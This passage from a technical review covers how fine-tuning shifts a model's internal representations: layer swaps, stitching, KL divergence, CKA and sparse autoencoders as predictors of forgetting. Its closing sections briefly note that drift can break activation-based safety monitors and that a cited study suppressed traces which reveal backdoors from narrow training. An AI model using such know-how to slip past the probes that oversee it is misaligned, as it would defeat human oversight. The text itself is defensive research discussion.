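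Zhou compared seven published descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on a broader set of 1,400 prompts and found interactions ranging from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an instruction-tuned model. Zhou trained two further versions, one on computer code and one on biomedical text. Both had interactions close to zero on the same prompts, although training had reduced each version's loss on held-out text from its own subject by nearly 5%. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to 0.28. The test, like the geometric measures, can therefore miss a change if the prompts don't trigger it.

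### The same responses learned in two ways

The published models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so comparing them can't show what makes a change in the late layers depend on the early layers. Zhou therefore trained pairs of LoRA adapters with the same problems, target responses, optimiser, LoRA settings and number of updates. Each response answered a short problem in one of four forms: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One adapter in each pair was trained on prompts that requested the form in ordinary language, and the other on prompts that used an invented code for each form, such as "::DAX::".

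The two adapters' interactions differed greatly, even though both adapters produced the requested form at least 99.8% of the time in every run. Their updates were also similar in size, with norms between 9.19 and 9.71 on Qwen3-4B and between 10.68 and 10.84 on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and training seed | Ordinary instructions | Invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, seed 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
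| Qwen3-4B, seed 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, seed 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

Pooled over seeds, the difference was 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B (95% interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B (2.11 to 6.70). It was positive in all six pairs of runs. Zhou suggests that the original model can already interpret a request for JSON, so the late layers can use its existing state, whereas the early layers must first learn what a new code means.

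The direction of the difference is better established than its size, which varies by a factor of three across seeds on each model. Five of the six Llama interactions are negative, meaning the late change worked better on the original state than on the fine-tuned one, perhaps because the fine-tuned early layers had already produced part of the same effect. The size also depends on how the output is scored. Zhou changed the comparison token during the analysis because the original choice differed between the two kinds of prompt in nearly every case. Scoring only the target token leaves the difference on Llama almost unchanged at 4.13 but reduces it on Qwen to 2.15, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

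The two adapters also received different prompts, and one had to learn the meaning of four codes that the other never saw. The experiment therefore doesn't compare two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs. It still shows that near-perfect compliance, identical target responses and matched update sizes together don't determine how much the late layers rely on changes in the early ones.

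### Where to cut and which tokens to score

The interaction depends on the depth of the cut. Zhou repeated the five-family test at seven depths, four of which appear here.

| Late layers begin at | Average interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| 40% of depth | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.69 |
| 80% | 1.15 |
| Final block only | 0.34 |

The interaction was positive in every family at all seven depths, so the finding doesn't depend on one particular choice of cut. Its size can depend on the cut, though, because a later cut leaves fewer layers in the late group, and a change in layer 25 of 32 can move from the late group to the early one. Interactions from studies that cut at different depths are therefore hard to compare.

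The choice of token matters more. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first one. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at a position before the models disagreed, only 3% remained. The headline figures thus describe the points where the two models part ways, which may be a small share of a text, and an average over all tokens could be much lower. Such points can still affect the final answer. On school mathematics problems, Zhou made the instruction-tuned Llama take either its own token or the original model's at an early disagreement, then let it continue normally. It solved 74.9% of the problems with its own token and 71.7% with the other. (This experiment didn't use mixed models.)

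Other checks rule out more technical explanations. Rotating one model's states to fit the other's left the interaction at 1.615, compared with 1.609 without the rotation, so a mismatch of coordinates between the models doesn't explain the result. The rotation was fitted on half the prompts and tested on the rest. All four combinations used the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and output matrix, and using the original model's instead gave 1.704 rather than 1.680. Putting a model's own state back into it reproduced its logits exactly, as it should if the code is correct.

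### Stitching and what it can hide

Unlike a model and its fine-tuned copy, separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so researchers who want to combine them use model stitching. They take the early layers of one network, the sender, and the late layers of another, the receiver, and place a small trainable map T between them. For an input x, the stitched network computes

late_receiver(T(early_sender(x)))

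T is usually an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Training adjusts only T. If the stitched network performs about as well as the receiver did, researchers have traditionally concluded that the two representations contain similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) that this reading can be badly wrong. They trained one image classifier to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers, and trained and tested the map between them on colour patches. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every cut, although no picture contained a digit. It also worked when they replaced the colour network's activations with random vectors grouped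 into clusters. In another test, they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map to make the network label each 7 as an 8, each 8 as a 9 and so on. This also worked, especially in the later layers.

The map only needs a separate cluster for each class. It can then send each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label, whatever the sender used to form the clusters. After connecting distant layers with high accuracy, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already suspected in *Model Stitching* that a stitch might find unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer. Their measurements of the stitched activations were inconclusive.

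*How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2025) provides stronger evidence for this. The paper stitched layers within a single network, where every layer ought to be most similar to itself. Stitches trained for accuracy identified the correct layer only 64% of the time in a convolutional network and 24% in a small vision transformer. Detectors trained on the receiver's normal activations could often distinguish them from the stitched ones. Stitches trained instead to reproduce the receiver's activations identified the correct layer every time.

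In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) describe a stricter procedure that also tests whether the two networks ignore the same things. They adjust a noise image until the sender represents it almost exactly like a real picture, then train the map to reproduce the receiver's response to the noise. If the receiver relies on something the sender ignores, it will respond differently to the noise and the picture, and the map can't reproduce both responses. Under this procedure, agreement between an ordinary classifier and one that relied on a coloured pixel fell to chance. So far, they have tested it only on image classifiers.

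With a fine-tuned copy, it is best to join the layers directly, without a trainable map. A direct join has nothing to train, so it can't learn to assign labels to clusters. A map could also hide real damage by undoing a rotation that the frozen layers in the actual model can't correct. Even a successful direct swap shows only that the receiving layers can produce the measured output from the state they receive. That state may have lost information that the output doesn't need.

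### States that neither model produces

A network that mixes layers from the two models combines states and weights that never occurred together in training. *Represented but misread* includes a clear example from Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. The model had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The score, d′, is 0 at chance and negative if the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round.

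| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | −0.50 |

The early layers clearly matter, because scores were better with the original early layers than with the fine-tuned ones. But the fine-tuned early layers lowered scores far more when combined with the original late layers than they did in the fine-tuned model, so −0.50 does not measure the share of the decline that arose in the first eight layers.

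As a control, the study tested models mixed at the same cuts on a task that fine-tuning had barely affected, judging whether factual statements were true. All the mixed models scored within 0.08 of the range between the two unmixed ones, so mixing layers doesn't damage the models in general. However, the models were good at this task but near chance on authorship, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts, so the control is less reassuring about the authorship results.

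Swapping only part of a state can also produce a state that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a layer's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This does no harm if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and the output may then be right for the wrong reason.

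Measuring how far a swapped state lies from natural ones doesn't reliably show whether the swap succeeded through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and tested whether distance could identify the swaps that succeeded through them. On a task about gendered pronouns, the usual nearest-neighbour distance did worse than chance in every model. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on neurons operating outside their natural range. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, one search method produced a rate of about 30%, but it was designed to avoid the directions the model normally uses. These swaps were between inputs to one model, and the rates may differ for swaps between two models.

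Zhou's controls show that the interaction is not an artefact of the coordinates, the output matrix or one particular cut. But the mixed models still process unfamiliar states, so a large interaction could partly reflect late layers that perform poorly on any unfamiliar state.

### When one side of the cut is frozen

After partial fine-tuning, some of the four combinations may be identical.

| Where the trained parameters are | Early state | Late layers | Interaction |
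|---|---|---|---|
| Only above the cut | Same in both models | Different | Always 0 |
| Only below the cut | Different | Same in both models | Always 0 |
| On both sides | Different | Different | Can take any value |

If all the late layers are frozen, Y(O, F) equals Y(O, O) and Y(F, F) equals Y(F, O), so both replacement effects are zero. These zeros don't show whether the frozen layers depend on the new state. The full test is informative only when both sides of the cut have trained parameters, as they do with adapters at every layer. Adapters also make a second model unnecessary, because switching them off on one side of the cut gives the mixed combinations.

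*Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes between copying weights from one model to another and copying activations while both models process the same input. When the late layers are frozen, copying their weights does nothing because they are the same in both models, but copying their activations can change the output a great deal. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps activations one layer at a time to locate the effects of training on human preferences. In a partially fine-tuned model, the same method could point to a layer that was never trained, because changes from earlier layers pass through it.

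Swapping the entire state is uninformative here too. If the cut lies above the last trained layer, giving the original model the fine-tuned state at every position should make its outputs exactly match those of the fine-tuned model. This is a useful check on the code, but learning about the representations requires swapping only part of the state.

The frozen layer in the earlier linear example has weights (1, 2), so its output doesn't change when its input moves along (2, −1). If fine-tuning moves the input from (4, 3) to (7, 4), the output rises from 10 to 15. The drift, (3, 1), is the sum of (2, −1) and (1, 2), which are equally long. Adding only (2, −1) to the original state leaves the output at 10, while adding only (1, 2) raises it to 15. Half of the drift, measured by squared length, therefore has no effect on this layer's output. The same procedure works for a direction found with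 a probe or a crosscoder. If adding the drift along that direction to the original state barely changes the output, while adding the rest of the drift reproduces the fine-tuned model's output, then the frozen layers make little use of the measured change on those inputs, though they might use it on others.

One can also swap the state at only some positions in the text. *Represented but misread* did this with OLMo 2 7B, whose original version was poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Supervised fine-tuning raised its d′ from 0.34 to 3.09 on 100 pairs of statements. Copying the fine-tuned state into the original model after layer 12, only at the words of the statement, raised d′ to 2.59, which is 82% of the gain from fine-tuning. The later layers were all the original ones, as if they had been frozen, so they could evidently use the new representation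 without further training.

The same swap achieved only 33% of the improvement at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onwards. By then, the later positions had already attended to the statement and contained the result. A swap that has no effect may therefore have been made too late in the network, so it is worth repeating at several depths before concluding that the drift does not affect the frozen layers.

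## When output measures are enough and when hidden drift matters

Users see only a model's outputs. Internal drift does not affect them if later layers ignore it, or if a layer's activations have only rotated and the next trained layer has adjusted. Output measures are also not limited to training loss. The retention scores that distinguished Aguilar's models, for example, came from multiple-choice answers. Measuring internal representations is therefore worthwhile only if it finds something that a good output test would miss or find too late.

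### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found an output measure that predicted forgetting better than the internal distances they tried. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from supplied answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. When the two kinds of model performed equally well on the new task, the supervised models had lost more performance on unrelated benchmarks.

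Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's inputs, so one can estimate it without listing and testing every old ability. A model has to change its outputs on the new task to learn it, but some ways of learning the task change them much more than others.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits, then tested it on the clothing. On the digit task, any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The table gives invented probabilities for a picture of an even digit.

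| Answer | Original model | Fine-tuned model A | Fine-tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.95 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 (each) | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.01 |
| Odd digits (each) | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| KL divergence from the original (nats) | – | 0.14 | 2.01 |

Both fine-tuned models get the parity right with probability 0.99, but B now assigns almost no probability to four of the five acceptable answers. RL tends to produce models like A because it reinforces answers the model already gives, while supervised training on the label 0 produces models like B.

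Shenfeld and colleagues ran about 500 variations of each training method and fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, weighted by the original model's probabilities | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, weighted by the fine-tuned model's probabilities | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
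| Euclidean distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Distance between activations (two versions) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Size of the weight change (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

This comparison is weaker evidence against internal measures than it seems. It covers only the small network, and the activation measures were plain distances, which count harmless rotations as change. One of the output measures did no better than these distances. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared those models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a version of CKA that considers only near neighbours. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised training to similar accuracy. Internal drift therefore accompanied forgetting in the language models too, and this kind of measure might have predicted forgetting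 well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated KL. For each digit picture, they calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least, then used those labels for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did under RL. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the new labels change the weight updates and hidden layers as well as the outputs. They say they cannot yet explain why a larger KL on the new task should disrupt old abilities.

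### Where the pattern breaks down

Other researchers have confirmed the difference between the training methods more consistently than the role of KL. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgets less, and traced this to training on the model's own answers. Removing RL's explicit KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. This is consistent with the argument of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also used no such penalty, that RL keeps KL small without one.

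*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) challenges the prediction more directly, testing it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one training dataset, a larger KL correlated moderately with more forgetting. On another, BioASQ, KL often correlated negatively with forgetting how to follow instructions. Each correlation uses only six values, so its absolute value would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

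KL may also relate differently to forgetting under different training methods. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO, a common form of RL, with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score best. Old-task performance fell as KL rose under evolution strategies, but stayed stable over a wide range of KL under GRPO. *GFT* (2026) nevertheless uses KL as a stand-in for forgetting. This fits its results, in which supervised training had both the largest KL and the worst forgetting, but the paper compares only three methods.

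Measuring KL on the old task's own prompts gives a guarantee instead of a tendency. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on how far performance can fall. Suppose answers are H tokens long, the average KL per token is k, and each answer receives a score between 0 and 1. The KL for a whole answer is then Hk, and the average score can't fall by more than

√(Hk / 2)

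With 200-token answers and a KL of 0.0001 nats per token, the limit is ten percentage points. With 0.01 nats per token, it is 100 percentage points, which rules out no difference at all. Calculating this bound doesn't require access to the hidden layers, but the bound is useful only when agreement is extremely close.

### Predicting what CLIP will forget

Internal measures can also predict forgetting. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) followed up the CLIP experiments described earlier with 48 LoRA and full fine-tuning runs on satellite images and pet breeds. Xia measured each model on about 200 unlabelled pictures from its new task and tested which measurements predicted the share of the original model's CIFAR-100 accuracy that it kept. The table gives rank correlations, first for those runs and then for 48 further runs on textures and traffic signs.

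| Measurement | First two tasks | Two further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original, averaged over 12 blocks | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Cosine distance between output vectors | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Size of the weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Change in the spread of attention | 0.36 | 0.31 |

CKA predicted retention almost perfectly, and equally well after the first of six passes through the data. But the second row is an output measure, because those vectors are the image encoder's output. With only 16 combinations of task, method and learning rate in the first group, Xia could not establish that CKA was better than output distance or weight change. Output distance was slightly better for choosing among equally accurate satellite-image models. Choosing by output distance gave a model that kept 56.9% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 50.1% when choosing by CKA and an average of 41.2%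 when choosing at random.

The partial fine-tuning runs show why weight change is the less reliable guide. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the encoder's weights more than training all the blocks at a lower rate, yet it kept 83.8% of the old accuracy, compared with 22.3% for training all the blocks. In the last-block run, the other eleven blocks were frozen and could not drift, so the average CKA across the twelve blocks must have been at least 11/12, or 0.917.

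Xia describes all these findings as correlational. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones restored most of the lost accuracy, but averaging reverses every effect of training at once, so it doesn't show that the drift caused the drop in accuracy.

### New facts that overwrite old ones

The 11% hidden-state drift reported near the beginning comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning. In the experiment, Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The researchers then tested the model on real places left out of training.

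| Training | Drift at layer 14 | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, realistic names | About 11% | 10.3 points |
| Ordinary, random identifiers | About 5% | 2.1 points |
| Self-distillation, realistic names | About 5% | About 3 points |

By varying the names and the training method, the researchers showed that both affect forgetting. Drift rose and fell with forgetting, but the researchers never put the old layer 14 states back into the fine-tuned model to see whether the right answers returned, so drift may not have caused the forgetting.

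Their own mathematical explanation doesn't need any drift in the representations of places. It treats the model's knowledge as a table of associations between places and countries. Learning one new association changes the logit of a country for an old place by

(push towards that country) × (overlap between the two places' representations)

Suppose learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Bergadena's logit for Greece by 2, and the model prefers Italy to Greece for Milan by 1.2 logits. If the overlap between the two cities' representations is 0.71, Milan's logit for Greece rises by 1.42 and the model gets Milan wrong. If the overlap is 0.45, the logit rises by 0.90 and the model still prefers Italy. The two overlap values are the average similarities that the study measured between real cities and the two kinds of invented name in the original model's last layer. Milan's representation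 stays fixed here, so comparing activations at that layer would show no change.

Self-distillation penalises changes in the outputs, but it also kept internal drift low. A penalty on weight changes left forgetting near 10 points. In this case, at least, controlling the outputs was enough to protect most of the old knowledge.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used 16,000 real facts, half of them unfamiliar to the model, and also tried partial fine-tuning. The original model knew the held-out facts well.

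| What training updated | Unfamiliar facts learned | Familiar training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | – | 90.8% |

A simple quiz was enough to measure what the model forgot and learned. Accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points in ordinary training and 2 with self-distillation. Freezing the attention layers didn't help, although it had in Aguilar's experiments. Freezing the feed-forward layers preserved the old facts, but only because the model hardly learned any new ones.

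The quiz does have to include facts that the original model knew less well. Ordinary training lowered accuracy by about 21 points on facts the model had answered correctly only some of the time, compared with 13 points on well-known facts. Training only on familiar facts left well-known facts intact, but accuracy on facts the model barely knew fell from around 16% to 4% or 5%, which a quiz on well-known facts alone would have missed.

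### Tools that read the original activations

Hidden drift matters to anyone who monitors a model's activations, because it can break their tools without users noticing. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's final image representations and applied it to fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

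| Model | CKA with the original | Variance left unexplained by the autoencoder | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned and original weights averaged | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

A value above 1 in the third column means that the autoencoder's errors were larger than the variation it was supposed to describe, so it had become useless. The safety probes that Tsatsos tested were less fragile and still worked after the direction they were meant to detect had turned by 30 degrees. Because tools differ in this way, the only safe course is to test the tool on the fine-tuned model.

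Morelli and colleagues then used the autoencoder to limit drift during training. If Δr is the change in an image's representation, Δs the change in its feature values and W the matrix of feature directions, they penalise

‖Δr − WΔs‖²

which is the part of the drift that the old features can't express. They also penalise features that were inactive for the same image in the original model. Training can then strengthen "ladder" in a picture of a fire engine and weaken "red paint", but it is costly to add a feature that wasn't there. The method matched or beat the best existing ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on related tests with different kinds of pictures.

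This is stronger causal evidence than the hallucination study provides, because the penalty acts on the representation itself. Limiting drift helped preserve performance on unfamiliar pictures. It is less clear that the features mattered, since Morelli and colleagues note that a plain penalty on ‖Δr‖² recovers most of the benefit. The representation also feeds straight into the final classifier, so restricting it comes close to restricting the outputs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that drift in earlier layers is harmful when the outputs stay the same.

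### Starting points for further training

Two models with similar scores may respond differently to more training. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty for changes along each weight matrix's strongest directions during supervised training on mathematics. All the weights could change, but the penalty kept the hidden states closer to the original model's. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks before and after further training with RL.

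| Model | Ordinary training, then RL | With the penalty, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.70 → 26.99 | 26.01 → 27.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.81 → 43.24 | 39.20 → 45.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.65 → 27.73 | 26.86 → 28.96 |

The penalised models finished ahead, but most of their lead was already visible before RL. Only on Qwen2.5-7B did the penalised version gain noticeably more from RL than the ordinary one, by 0.9 points. Llama's average on six tests outside mathematics is a better example of a difference that was barely visible before RL. The ordinary version rose from 43.31 to 43.89, while the penalised version rose from 43.40 to 45.21. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, the ordinary version gained slightly more on the same tests. These results make it plausible that models with similar output scores can differ in what they will learn next, but they are weak evidence for it.

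The results also suggest that more drift doesn't always mean more damage. On Qwen2.5-3B, a method called DFT, which gives less weight to tokens the model finds unlikely, moved the hidden states especially far. It still scored 43.83 outside mathematics, above the penalised model's 42.76 but below the original's 47.32. It also learned less mathematics. Because the penalty acted on the weights, the study can't show that hidden-state drift caused any of the losses.

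### Blackwell's twelve LoRA runs

Blackwell's *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* makes the stronger claim that internal change and output change can move in opposite directions. The evidence is 12 LoRA runs described in a blog post. Blackwell trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of text for 50 steps each, with adapters only in the attention layers. Blackwell then used crosscoders to measure changes in the activations of the feed-forward layers, which could drift even though the layers themselves were frozen. The claim concerns the four models with 70 billion parameters.

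| Training text (70B models) | Internal change (crosscoder ratio) | KL divergence of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca (instructions and responses) | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80. With four models, there are only 24 ways to pair the rankings, and eight of them give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 8/24, or about 0.33. Even a perfect correlation of −1 would give 0.083, so four models are too few to settle the question. Over all 12 runs, the correlation is +0.71, though Blackwell reasonably points out that larger models tend to score higher on both measures.

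The advertising model is the main example of hidden change, but its output KL of 0.478 is not small, although Blackwell writes that it "barely moves". If the figure is in nats and weighted by the original model's probabilities, the fine-tuned model typically assigns tokens sampled from the original only 0.62 times their original probability. In the same post, Blackwell calls a KL of 0.49 in the 8B model trained on Seneca "substantial", and an output test would have flagged both models.

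Whether Alpaca counts as the least changed model depends on the internal measure and the layers examined. By CKA, its late-layer activations changed more than those of any other 70B model.

Blackwell also tested causation by changing features inside the trained Alpaca model. Moving the features that the crosscoder had identified back towards their original values partly reversed the change in the model's outputs, whereas changing random features did not, so the identified features affected its behaviour. It doesn't follow that the advertising model contains a large internal change with no effect on behaviour, and the 12 runs give little reason to think that models with more internal change generally show less change in their outputs.

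### What each test costs and what it misses

For someone who has both sets of weights, simple internal and output measures take about the same compute, because each requires one pass of the same inputs through both models. Storage is also similar, since each token in Llama-3.1-8B produces about 131,000 residual-stream activations across the 32 layers and about 128,000 logits. Tests differ more in the labels, extra training and access they require.

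| Test | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss or new-task accuracy | Nothing beyond the usual training checks | Any loss outside the new task |
| KL divergence on new-task inputs | Both models' probabilities, no labels | Forgetting that doesn't follow the usual pattern |
| KL divergence on varied text | The same, with a broader set of inputs | Rare prompts and changes to unlikely tokens |
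| Old-task retention | Labelled questions for each ability | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
| CKA or Procrustes distance | Both sets of weights and a few hundred unlabelled inputs | Rotations, shared shifts and, with CKA, weak directions |
| Old probes | Existing probes and labelled examples | Everything the probes weren't built to read |
| Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders | A dictionary, which is expensive to train | Changes that the dictionary reconstructs badly |
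| Layer swaps | Many runs of mixed models | Changes that the chosen prompts don't trigger |

Broader output tests are usually the best next step after the training loss, because they measure declines in performance that users would notice. Their weakness is that they cover only the inputs someone chooses. If a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. The sample would need around 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

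Internal tests can sometimes find such changes without the right prompt, as Minder and colleagues did for narrow training using activation differences. But Petrowitsch and colleagues suppressed that kind of trace, so an internal test that finds nothing on ordinary text can't rule out a backdoor either.

The easiest internal test is often the most specific one. If a company's safety monitor uses a probe on layer 20, the company can check directly whether the monitor still works by running the old probe on a few hundred labelled examples from the fine-tuned model. Neither a CKA of 0.95 at that layer nor perfect retention on every benchmark would show this.
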